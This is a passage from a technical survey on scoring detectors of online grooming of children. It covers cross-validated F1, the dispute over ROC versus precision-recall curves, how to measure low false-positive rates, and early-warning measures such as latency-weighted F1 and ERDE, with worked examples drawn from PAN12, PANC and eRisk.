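The average of the four F1 scores is 69%. Calculating F1 from the average precision and average recall gives 73%. Adding up the counts gives 14 true positives, 19 false alarms and 1 miss, for an F1 of 28 ÷ 48, or 58%. Researchers have used all three methods, and most of the papers that Forman and Scholz looked at did not specify which one they used.

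The problem is worse when a detector flags nothing in one fold, because its precision there is undefined. In a second example, with 16 positives, the pooled counts give an F1 of 77%. Averaging over the folds gives 67% if that fold counts as zero and 89% if it is left out. Software may report either average without telling the user which it used.

Forman and Scholz compared these methods by simulating ten-fold cross-validation a million times for classifiers whose true F1 they knew. Pooling the counts across folds was almost unbiased. Skipping undefined folds made scores too high, and counting them as zero made scores too low when positives were rare. Counting them as zero also favours detectors that raise more false alarms, because these are less likely to flag nothing in a fold.

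Grooming data are prone to this problem. The PAN12 training set has 142 predators, or about 14 per fold in ten-fold cross-validation. If an evaluator counts segments instead, the positives can't be spread evenly across folds, because one predator accounts for 9% of them and has to stay in a single fold. The safest course is to add up the true positives, false alarms and misses over all folds, calculate F1 once and publish the three totals.

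### Which score answers which question

The choice of summary score should depend on how serious a missed predatory message is compared with a false alarm. Evaluations should always report precision and recall too, because a detector that misses most grooming can get the same score as one that overwhelms its reviewers with false alarms.

| Question | Score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
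| Which detector does least harm, given how bad each error is? | Expected cost or net benefit | The cost ratio, or a range of ratios |
| How many alerts will be right? | Precision at the platform's prevalence | The estimated prevalence |
| How much of the grooming does the detector find? | Recall | The number of positives and an interval |
| Which detector finds most in a queue of fixed length? | Recall at k | The best recall possible with that k |
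| Which detector balances precision and recall best on one test set, when nobody has set costs? | F1 on the predatory class | Prevalence and the F1 of flagging everything |
| Which does best when one error clearly matters more, but the exact costs are unknown? | F-beta, with β fixed in advance | The reason for β and the number of items flagged |
| Do the flags match the truth better than chance? | Matthews coefficient | Prevalence and all four counts |
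| Does the detector separate the two classes, whatever the prevalence? | Balanced accuracy | The false-positive rate |
| How well does a system recognise several kinds of harm, if each matters equally? | Macro F1 over the kinds of harm, without the "safe" class | F1 for each kind, and the formula |

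## Comparing detectors across all thresholds

F1, the Matthews coefficient and expected cost each describe a detector at one threshold. An evaluator may not have chosen a threshold yet, so many studies compare detectors across all thresholds, using a curve and the area under it.

### Building the two curves

In an invented example, a detector has scored ten chats, three of them predatory. The evaluator sorts the chats by score and lowers the threshold one chat at a time.

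| Chats flagged | Score of the last one | Label of the last one | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | Predatory | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.91 | Innocent | 33% | 14% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.88 | Predatory | 67% | 14% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.72 | Innocent | 67% | 29% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.60 | Innocent | 67% | 43% | 40% |
| 6 | 0.55 | Predatory | 100% | 43% | 50% |
| 7 | 0.31 | Innocent | 100% | 57% | 43% |
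| 8 | 0.20 | Innocent | 100% | 71% | 38% |
| 9 | 0.12 | Innocent | 100% | 86% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.05 | Innocent | 100% | 100% | 30% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Each row of the table gives one point on each curve.

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen predatory chat scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. The three predatory chats outscore seven, six and four of the seven innocent ones, so the predatory chat scores higher in 17 of the 21 pairs, which gives an area of 0.81. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the prevalence.

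The area under the precision-recall curve is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Researchers usually calculate it as average precision, the mean of the precision at each positive, which here is (100% + 67% + 50%) ÷ 3, or 0.72. A random detector's area would be close to the prevalence, which is about 0.3 on data like these and about 0.001 on the users in PAN12's test set.

Joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines can greatly overestimate the area under it, because precision doesn't change linearly with recall. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives an example with one known point, at 2% recall and 100% precision, on data where under 1% of items are positive. The correct area is 0.031, but a straight line from that point to the end of the curve gives 0.50.

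### What a ROC area of 0.99 can hide

A ROC area of 0.99 means that, on average, 1% of innocent chats score higher than a predatory one. If 100 of a million chats are predatory, an average of about 10,000 innocent chats score higher than each predatory one. Very different detectors can have this same average, as three invented examples show.

| How the detector ranks the million chats | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
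|---|---|---|
| 99 predatory chats at the top, the other at the very bottom | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Predatory and innocent scores form two overlapping bell curves | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 innocent chats at the top, then all 100 predatory ones | 0.99 | 0.005 |

The detector in the last row is unusable because a moderator would read 10,000 innocent chats before reaching a predatory one, and precision would never rise above 1%.

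Detectors usually behave more like the middle row. If the two bell curves have the same width, the detector performs as follows at four thresholds.

| False-positive rate | Predatory chats found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 1,000 | 5.5% |
| 0.01% | 33 | 100 | 25% |
| 0.001% | 16 | 10 | 62% |

A false-positive rate of 0.1% here means 1,000 false alarms for 58 real finds, though the rate would look excellent in a paper. A moderation team might accept that for a review queue. Automatic bans would be unacceptable even at one false alarm per 100,000 innocent chats, because more than a third of the flags would still be wrong.

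### The dispute over which curve to use

Davis and Goadrich are the usual source for the advice to prefer precision-recall curves when positives are rare. They argued that ROC curves can give "an overly optimistic view" of performance on such data, because a large rise in false alarms barely moves the false-positive rate when there are so many negatives. Precision compares false alarms with true positives, so the same rise lowers it noticeably.

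Davis and Goadrich (2006) also proved that a detector's ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same counts for any one data set. If one detector's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve isn't either. The areas under the curves can rank two detectors differently only when the detectors' curves cross. In the paper's example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, a detector that ranks over half the positives very highly has a ROC area of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514. Its rival has a higher ROC area, 0.875, but a precision-recall area of only 0.038, and would find far fewer positives in a short queue.

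Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, based their argument on how people read the graphs. They simulated a detector on 1,000 positives, once with 1,000 negatives and once with 10,000. At 50% recall, false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600 and precision fell from about 75% to 25%, but the ROC plot didn't change.

They also re-tested five programs that look for a type of gene, on data in which 0.8% of the examples were positive. The program with the best ROC area, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of only 0.054. Another had a lower ROC area, 0.772, but about twice the precision-recall area, 0.106.

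Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues ran similar simulations in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024) and drew the opposite conclusion. They argue that the ROC plot stays the same because only the mix of items has changed, not the detector. They conclude that a high ROC area on rare positives is not inflated, and that the precision-recall area reflects one particular prevalence.

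Their argument holds if the extra negatives resemble the old ones. They also tested adding easy negatives, and the ten-chat ranking shows the same effect.

| Test data | Innocent chats | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ranking | 7 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Ten copies of each innocent chat | 70 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| 63 easy innocent chats added at the bottom | 70 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

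Padding a test set with one-word greetings can greatly raise a grooming detector's area under the ROC curve, even though the detector is no better at telling grooming from flirting. The area under the precision-recall curve changes little with this padding, but it falls when the test set contains more ordinary innocent chats.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the claim that the precision-recall area is generally better when positives are rare. They express both areas as averages over the positives, taking each positive's score in turn as the threshold:

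ROC area = 1 − average of the false-positive rate

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false-positive rate ÷ share of all items flagged)

The division in the second formula gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, where the detector has flagged few chats. In the ten-chat ranking, an innocent chat sits directly above a predatory one at ranks 2 and 3 and again at ranks 5 and 6. Swapping either pair raises the ROC area from 0.81 to 0.86. Swapping the upper pair raises the precision-recall area from 0.72 to 0.83, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.76. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two areas should depend on where in the ranking mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are.

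This weighting can also favour some groups of users over others. If one group has a much higher prevalence, the single correction that most increases the area under the precision-recall curve will almost certainly be within that group. The proof of this result assumes that the detector's scores are calibrated for the group with the lower prevalence.

In simulations of two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing changes to the detector by the area under the precision-recall curve mostly helped the 5% group, and in one version made the detector worse for the 1% group. Choosing by the area under the ROC curve helped both groups. In four real data sets, results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence, but the bias became clearer as the gap widened. A grooming detector for several languages could have this problem if some languages have far more labelled cases than others.

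McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the area under the precision-recall curve better than the area under the ROC curve for rare positives. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The 424 papers most often credited Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the precision-recall curve but never said that the area under it should replace the area under the ROC curve.

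They recommend the ROC area when comparing detectors without a particular use in mind, or when misses are worse than false alarms. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are worse and fairness between groups isn't a concern. They would still report both.

The advice for cases where misses are especially harmful doesn't suit grooming detection, because it assumes that a service worried about misses will set a low threshold and review much of the ranking. With 100 predatory chats in a million, a queue of 10,000 chats already has a false-positive rate of about 1%. The other 99% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis covers thresholds that few teams could use. Swapping a predatory chat with the harmless chat ranked just above it raises the ROC area as much at rank 500,000 as at rank 50, but no moderator would see the change at rank 500,000.

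### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Recent papers still differ on which curve to prefer. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (April 2026) repeats the advice that precision-recall curves are often more informative for skewed data. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a method for classifying rare cases, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier in support of preferring the area under the precision-recall curve. But *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, uses the ROC area as its main measure and the precision-recall area as a secondary check.

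*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of software that looks for a rare heart condition, gives a better reason for choosing average precision, which is that it responds to the top of the ranked list, where a screening tool works. The study also notes that low prevalence doesn't cap the score, since a perfect ranking gets 1 at any prevalence.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) explains that the precision-recall area is usually lower than the ROC area when positives are rare because the two measure different things, not because the ROC area overestimates performance. It also warns against confusing how rare a condition is with how serious it is to miss. *AUC is not the problem*, a reply to critics of the ROC area, argues that many of their complaints apply to any measure used alone.

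Medical results in Ventura (2026) support that last point. A model predicting which patients would need kidney replacement therapy had a ROC area of 0.928, but its precision was 0.539 and its recall 0.372. Rebalancing the data raised recall and lowered precision but hardly moved the ROC area, so a reader who saw only the ROC area would have missed the change in the balance of errors.

### Precision-recall areas from different data sets

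The precision-recall area depends on prevalence, so scores from different data sets can't be compared directly. *Tackling Online Abuse* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2019) describes one data set in which harassment makes up 0.87% of the posts from a games site, and another in which 33% of the tweets are offensive. A random detector would have a precision-recall area of about 0.009 on the first and 0.33 on the second. The bell-curve detector above has a ROC area of 0.99 at every prevalence, but its precision-recall area is about 0.77 at a prevalence of 1%, 0.5 at 0.1% and 0.25 at 0.01%.

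Dividing the area by the prevalence shows how many times better than random a detector is, but the result still changes with the prevalence. For the bell-curve detector, it would rise from 77 at a prevalence of 1% to about 2,500 at 0.01%. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of errors that language models make when they use software tools, compares models this way. Richardson and colleagues tried dividing by the prevalence, subtracting it and rescaling the area between the prevalence and 1. None of these removed the effect of prevalence, because the size of that effect depends on the shape of each detector's curve.

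A more elaborate correction comes from Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, who rescaled both axes in 2015:

precision gain = (precision − prevalence) ÷ [(1 − prevalence) × precision]

recall gain = (recall − prevalence) ÷ [(1 − prevalence) × recall]

A random detector then has a precision gain of about zero at any prevalence. This makes the area useful when prevalence varies widely, as in *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict where species live. But the area has no lower limit. One model's median score across species was 0.87 and its worst was −71.6, so the benchmark reports medians instead of means. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox, describes another problem with the original calculation and offers a version that covers only part of the recall axis.

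The correction has a more basic drawback for detecting grooming. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a recall of only 1% gives a recall gain of 0.99. Nearly all of the horizontal axis therefore covers thresholds at which the detector finds fewer than 1% of predatory chats.

A simpler method is to choose one prevalence for all the data sets, recalculate precision at every threshold with the conversion formula given earlier, and draw the curves. Opitz describes a version that makes all classes equally common. Evaluators of grooming detectors should use the platform's estimated prevalence instead, because precision calculated at 50% prevalence would hide most false alarms.

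### Measures for the thresholds a service can use

A service can work out which part of the ROC curve matters to it:

highest acceptable false-positive rate = false alarms the team can review ÷ innocent chats

A team that can review 1,000 false alarms a day from 10 million chats needs a false positive rate of at most 0.01%. Recall at that rate is the share of grooming chats the detector would catch within the team's capacity. Like the ROC curve, it doesn't depend on prevalence.

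Two of Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulated detectors have the same ROC area, but one places many more of its positives at the top of the ranking, which they call good early retrieval. The figures below follow from their published score distributions.

| Measure | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at a 10% false-positive rate | 56% | 34% |
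| Recall at 1% | 32% | 4% |
| Recall at 0.1% | 18% | 0.4% |
| Partial ROC area up to 10%, rescaled | 0.71 | 0.57 |

If 100 of a million chats are predatory and the false positive rate is limited to 0.1%, both detectors would raise about 1,000 false alarms. One would find about 18 of the predatory chats, and the other would probably find none.

The partial ROC area in the last row counts only the part of the curve up to a chosen false-positive rate, L. If A is the area under that part, the McClish correction rescales it so that random scores get 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1:

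rescaled area = ½ × [1 + (A − L² ÷ 2) ÷ (L − L² ÷ 2)]

Richardson and colleagues recommend the partial ROC area when the top of the ranking matters most. In one of their tests, on predicting which parts of an antibody bind to a target, a leading model beat a simple baseline by only 0.02 on the full ROC area (0.89 against 0.87), but by 0.07 on the partial area up to a 10% false positive rate.

They used 10% because it is customary in their field, and they suggest changing the limit only by factors of ten so that studies stay comparable. For detecting grooming, 10% is far too high, since it allows up to 100,000 false alarms per million innocent chats. Limits of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% would be more useful.

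*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* objects that a partial area lacks the simple interpretation of the full area, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Dividing the unscaled partial area by L makes it easier to interpret, because the result is the average recall over the allowed range. Up to a false positive rate of 0.1%, that average is 14% for the detector with good early retrieval and 0.2% for the other. Their rescaled areas are 0.57 and 0.50, which makes the better detector look nearly random. Evaluators should therefore report any partial area with its limit and the recall at that limit.

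Some services start from the recall they need. Precision at a required recall, the measure used in the cancer-imaging competition described earlier, gives the share of alerts that would be correct if the detector had to find, for example, 80% of the grooming. The evaluator has to calculate it at the platform's prevalence. It is unstable when there are few positives, because one hard-to-find predator's score can determine the threshold.

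For all these measures, the evaluator should choose the threshold on one set of chats and measure performance on another. A threshold chosen to give a rate of exactly 0.01% on the test set will often give a higher one on new chats. Davis and Goadrich likewise warn against picking the best points of a curve from test data. These measures depend only on the order of the scores, so they can't show whether a detector is calibrated.

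### Measuring a false-positive rate of one in 100,000

Testing a detector against a low limit on false alarms requires many innocent chats. By the rule of three, a detector has to raise no false alarms on 300,000 innocent chats before an evaluator can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000. Estimating the rate takes more chats. At a rate of one in 100,000, a million innocent chats would produce about ten false alarms, and a count of ten is compatible with a true average of anything from 5 to 18. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 false alarms, and therefore nearly 10 million innocent chats.

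Public grooming data are much too small to measure a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. At that rate, a detector would raise one or two false alarms on the roughly 151,000 innocent segments in PAN12's test part. PANC's test part has only 11,733, so the same detector would have an 89% chance of raising none. If a detector raises no false alarms on PANC, we therefore can't tell whether its true rate is one in 100,000 or ten times lower.

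To estimate the false-positive rate with less labelling, a platform can run the detector on 10 million unlabelled chats and have people label only the ones it flags. Since nearly all the chats are innocent, the false-positive rate is roughly the number of false alarms divided by 10 million. The calculation assumes independent errors, so the evaluator should also check whether a few talkative users caused most of the false alarms.

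Expert labels matter a great deal at such low false-positive rates. Suppose ordinary traffic contains one unrecognised grooming chat per 100,000. If a perfect detector flags that chat and a careless reviewer labels it harmless, the detector can appear to have a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

### Reading published results at a realistic prevalence

Grooming studies mostly publish precision, recall and F-scores at one threshold, so readers can't draw an ROC or precision-recall curve or find the recall at a stricter threshold. Recall at a stated false-positive rate is more useful. Chehbouni and colleagues report 83% recall at a nominal 1% false-positive rate, and Roblox reports 61% for its voice classifier at the same rate.

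The evaluation of Roblox's Sentinel has the opposite problem, because it gives a ROC area without a threshold. The area was 0.996 in the tuning test described earlier, which means that among a million ordinary users, an average of about 4,000 would score higher than a harmful one. It is impossible to tell from this average whether most harmful users rank above those 4,000 or below them.

*Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, on PAN12 and reported an F1 and an F0.5 of 0.99 for identifying predatory authors, so precision and recall must both be about 99%. The implications for a platform depend on how common predators were among the authors tested.

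An F1 of 0.99 can correspond to different false-positive rates, depending on how common predators are in the test set. If predators made up 3% of the test set, the share of PAN12 conversations that involve a groomer, the false-positive rate was about 0.03%. On a platform where one user in 10,000 is a predator, precision would then fall to about 24%. If the test set instead included every user in PAN12's test part, where predators make up 0.12%, the false-positive rate was about 0.001%, and precision on the same platform would be about 90%.

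Even the 90% precision is uncertain, because it would rest on about three false alarms among some 218,000 innocent users. By chance alone, the true precision could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. According to the study, some of the Omegle chats may also contain grooming, although PAN12 labels them non-predatory because of their source. One or more of the three false alarms could therefore be a real predator, and an evaluator could check this only by reading the chats.

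## Scoring warnings raised while a conversation is still running

ROC areas and F1 scores measure performance on finished chats, but a service that wants to stop grooming has to detect it while the chat is still running. An alert at message 1,500 counts as a true positive even if the abuse began after message 400. Vogt and colleagues therefore measure warning latency, the number of messages exchanged before the detector raises its warning.

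Warning latency is the number of messages sent before the software raises an alert. On a live service, the time somebody takes to act on the alert also matters, because the child isn't protected until then. The hours before the alert matter too, since 90 messages can be sent in one evening or over several weeks.

### Why a running chat is only "not flagged so far"

A detector can classify a running chat as grooming but not as harmless, because grooming may still appear in a later message. Vogt and colleagues' detector stops at its first warning and classifies a chat as non-grooming only if the chat ends without one.

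The eRisk competitions, which test software that looks for signs of depression and other risks in people's posts, have a similar rule. An alert about a user is final, but a team that has not raised one can still do so after the next post (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*).

An evaluator can count true negatives in a test set because every chat has a last message. On a live platform, a true negative is provisional because each new message is another chance of a false alarm, as in the earlier calculation for long chats. *TRACER* (2026), a study of early warnings about failing conversations with automated assistants, counts a successful conversation as a false alarm if the warning fires at any turn. A useful report would therefore give the false-positive rate at several chat lengths, such as the share of innocent chats flagged within 100 messages and within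 1,000.

### Latency-weighted F1

The usual way to combine accuracy and earliness is latency-weighted F1, which Sadeque and colleagues proposed in *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media*. The calculation has three steps. Each grooming chat that the detector caught first gets a penalty based on its warning latency, l:

penalty = −1 + 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−p × (l − 1)))

A warning after the first message has a penalty of 0, and the penalty approaches 1 as the warning gets later. The evaluator chooses p, which controls how fast it rises. The next two steps are

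speed = 1 − median penalty

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

Vogt and colleagues set the penalty to 0.5 at 90 messages, which makes p equal to ln(3) ÷ 89, or about 0.0123. Their BERT-base detector had a median latency of 18 messages, so p × (l − 1) is 0.21 and e^(−0.21) is 0.81. The penalty is −1 + 2 ÷ 1.81, or 0.10, so the speed is 0.90. Multiplying the speed by the detector's F1 of 0.89 gives a latency-weighted F1 of 0.80. The published values are slightly higher, at 0.91 and 0.81, probably because they are averages over three training runs.

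Evaluators conventionally set the penalty to 0.5 at the median chat length. For the complete predator chats in PANC, that would be 1,055 messages, which Vogt and colleagues considered far too late for a warning. They looked instead at the chats with labels for single messages, where about 20 grooming messages had typically appeared by message 90. The table shows how much the choice of half-way point matters. Its middle column uses eRisk's p of 0.0078, which puts that point at about 142 posts.

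| Median warning after | Speed, half-way point at 90 | Speed, half-way point at 142 | Speed, half-way point at 1,055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 messages | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 54 messages | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 200 messages | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 500 messages | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

Under the conventional setting, a detector that typically warns after 500 messages would keep three quarters of its F1. The 90-message setting is stricter but is still a judgement. The number of messages it took for a chat to accumulate 20 grooming messages had a standard deviation of about 200, and Vogt and colleagues think setting p separately for each chat would be better.

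A speed means little to a reader who doesn't know p. With p, the reader can recover the median latency:

median latency = 1 + ln[(2 − speed) ÷ speed] ÷ p

One detector tested by Chehbouni and colleagues had a speed of 0.69. That corresponds to a warning after about 53 messages if the half-way point is set at 90 messages, or after about 616 if it is set at 1,055.

### The skepticism setting

The rule described earlier, that five of the last ten windows must look like grooming, also controls the trade-off between early and accurate warnings. Vogt and colleagues call the required number of windows "skepticism" and tested every value from 1 to 10.

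As skepticism rose, precision increased while recall and speed fell for all three versions of BERT. Latency-weighted F1 hardly changed between skepticism values of 3 and 7, except for BERT-large, whose training runs differed too much to show a pattern. The score therefore doesn't help in choosing a value within that range, although a value of 3 would flag more innocent people than a value of 7. A service has to choose based on the consequences of false alarms, misses and delay.

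Neighbouring windows share up to 49 of their 50 messages, so five suspicious windows are much weaker evidence than five independent judgments. One heated exchange can stay inside the window long enough to trigger an alert by itself.

### How missing more chats can improve the score

The speed covers only the grooming chats that the detector caught. Misses lower F1, but they can raise the speed by more. Suppose a detector catches 40 of 100 grooming chats at message 18 and another 50 at message 200, and raises 10 false alarms on innocent chats. A second detector does the same but misses 20 of the chats that the first one caught at message 200.

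| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming chats caught | 90 | 70 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Median latency | 200 messages | 18 messages |
| Speed | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Latency-weighted F1 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

The second detector is worse in every practical respect, yet its score is five times as high because the median moved from the late group to the early one. *TRACER* avoids this problem by averaging earliness over all failed conversations and counting each missed one as zero. Averaging the speed of each chat in the same way gives 0.44 for the first detector and 0.41 for the second, which ranks them correctly.

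In the eRisk 2025 results, one entry had a perfect speed of 1.00 but a recall of 0.01, because it found only one of 102 depressed users. Several others flagged nearly every user almost immediately, which gave them a speed of 1.00 but an F1 of 0.20. Evaluations should therefore always report speed with recall and precision.

Latency-weighted F1 can also favour a detector that flags more innocent people. When Chehbouni and colleagues raised the threshold of their conventionally trained model to cap the false-positive rate at about 1%, down from 7%, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.85. The speed score fell from 0.83 to 0.69, so latency-weighted F1 dropped from 0.63 to 0.59. A team choosing between the two versions by latency-weighted F1 would pick the one with about seven times as many false alarms.

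For PANC, the two factors also come from different data, since F1 is measured on short segments and speed on complete predator chats. Multiplying them assumes that a detector's performance on segments is a fair guide to its performance on whole chats, and Vogt and colleagues say they don't know how good a guide it is.

### Did the alert come at a risky message?

Under the criterion described so far, any alert in a grooming chat is correct, whatever message triggered it. An and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, which counts an alert as correct only if the detector raises it at a risky message. They use the ChatCoder2 labels, which divide messages into exchanges of personal information, grooming, approaches to the victim, and messages that fit none of these. Only grooming and approach messages count as risky, because people exchange personal information in ordinary chats too.

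The SCoRL detector raised its alert at a risky message in 85.5% of the grooming chats, more than four times the rate of the earlier BERT-base design. That design raised nearly half of its alerts at lines unrelated to grooming and another 29% at exchanges of personal information. The older criterion counts all of these as successes. It also gives a higher speed score to alerts raised during the opening small talk, because they come early. In a grooming chat of 2,000 messages, even a detector that fires at random will probably raise an alert at some point, which would count as a catch.

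The next table compares that design with SCoRL and the other detector An and colleagues trained on message labels. The counts are calculated from the published precision and recall on their full test set.

| Detector | Innocent chats flagged | Grooming chats flagged at any message | Grooming chats flagged at a risky message | Latency-weighted F1, older criterion | Latency-weighted F1, stricter criterion |
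|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 252 | 69 | about 15 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Trained on message labels | 40 | 69 | 22 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| SCoRL | 56 | 68 | 59 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Which detector ranks first depends on the criterion. SCoRL is slower than the other two, with a speed of 0.57 against 0.63 and 0.69, because it learned to wait for clearer evidence.

An and colleagues' figures under the stricter criterion make sense only if a premature alert in a grooming chat counts as a false alarm and not as a miss. SCoRL's published recall of 98.3% is therefore 59 out of 60, which leaves out the nine grooming chats it flagged too soon. BERT-base gets a recall of 100%, although it flagged only about 15 of the 69 grooming chats at a risky message. A better measure is the share of all grooming chats with an alert at a risky message, which is 85.5% for SCoRL and about a fifth for BERT-base.

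The criterion may also be too strict for the earlier design, which waits for several suspicious windows before raising an alert, so an alert set off by a risky line can arrive a few harmless messages later. Accepting alerts up to a few messages after each risky one would be fairer. A premature alert in a real grooming chat can also be useful, because a moderator who keeps watching may still protect the child, but it achieves nothing if the moderator sees only small talk and closes the case.

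Only 69 test chats have the necessary labels, so the 95% interval for SCoRL's 85.5% runs from about 75% to 92%. The gap between SCoRL and BERT-base is far too large to be due to chance, but 69 chats are too few to measure small differences between future detectors.

### ERDE, the eRisk measure

The eRisk competitions also report the early risk detection error, or ERDE, which Losada and Crestani, in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*, introduced in 2016. It gives each user a cost, and the score is the average, so lower is better:

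| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| Miss | 1 |
| False alarm | The prevalence in the data |
| Correct alert after k posts | 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k − o)) |
| True negative | 0 |

Losada and Crestani suggest these costs for cases where a late alert is as bad as a miss. The evaluator chooses o, which works as a deadline, and eRisk reports results for o = 5 and o = 50 posts.

ERDE's penalty for late alerts rises very abruptly around the deadline, o. With o set to 50, an alert after 44 messages gets a penalty of 0.002 and one after 54 gets 0.98, nearly as much as a miss. These message counts are the median latencies of Vogt and colleagues' MobileBERT and BERT-large detectors, whose speeds would be 0.74 and 0.68. Parapar and colleagues list this sudden rise among ERDE's faults, along with the fact that a perfect system doesn't get an error of exactly zero and that the result is hard to interpret.

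The penalty for a false alarm causes more trouble for grooming. If it equals the prevalence, a miss is penalized 9 times as heavily as a false alarm when 11% of users are positive, and 10,000 times as heavily when one in 10,000 is. Flagging nobody then gives an ERDE equal to the prevalence, and flagging everybody at the first message gives almost the same score. In the eRisk results, with the deadline at 50 posts, entries that flagged virtually everyone had an ERDE of 0.10, the entry that found one depressed user had 0.11, and the best entries had 0.03. An evaluator who uses ERDE for grooming should replace the default with a penalty ratio chosen for the service.

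Trotzek and colleagues tried to fix ERDE in *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) by measuring delay as a percentage of each user's posts. Parapar and colleagues object that the number of posts still to come is never known when a system runs live. Using a percentage also penalizes late warnings too little in long chats, since a warning at message 200 of 2,000 counts as a delay of only 10%.

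### Newer proposals

Researchers have not yet agreed on a replacement. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) suggests an ERDE with a separate deadline for each user, much as Vogt and colleagues wanted a separate p for each chat. Instead of relying on a single setting, *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) varies the detector's threshold or other control, plots accuracy against earliness, and measures the area that the best combinations cover. For grooming, recall at a fixed false-positive rate would have to replace accuracy, since accuracy favours flagging nothing.

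Other researchers question whether an alert has to be final. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, tested 13 models that predict whether an online discussion will end in a personal attack. Ordinary scores stop at a model's first alert, so they can't distinguish a model that later corrects itself from one that doesn't. Tran and colleagues therefore propose a recovery score:

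recovery = (wrong alerts withdrawn − correct alerts withdrawn) ÷ all conversations

Two of the best models, Gemma2 9B and Mistral 7B, were almost equally accurate, at 71.0% and 70.7%, but Mistral had the better recovery score, 2.9 points against 1.8. However, a model can get a higher recovery score by raising more wrong alerts, because it then has more to withdraw. CRAFT, the least accurate model, had the highest score, 4.9, after wrongly flagging 55.5% of the calm conversations. The published rates imply that it withdrew about 43% of its wrong alerts, while Gemma2 withdrew about 49%.

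A detector can also wait before raising an alert. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, found that 61% of the best model's alerts came just before its own estimate of the tension fell. Nine volunteers did the same task as a game, reading one comment at a time. In their second round, they wrongly flagged 15.6% of the calm conversations, against 36.2% for the model, and only 24% of their alerts came just before a fall in tension. Making the model simulate possible next comments, and wait if the discussion might calm down, substantially reduced false alarms without lowering accuracy.

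Both ideas need care in grooming detection. A grooming chat that returns to small talk may be as dangerous as before, unlike an argument that has calmed down. Withdrawing an alert could make sense for a risk score on a moderator's screen, as long as the earlier score stays visible. Waiting for one more message does little harm at message 18, but a detector that keeps waiting can end up warning too late. A test of either method should therefore report how many grooming chats the detector had flagged by a fixed message, such as the 90th, out of all grooming chats, including those it missed.
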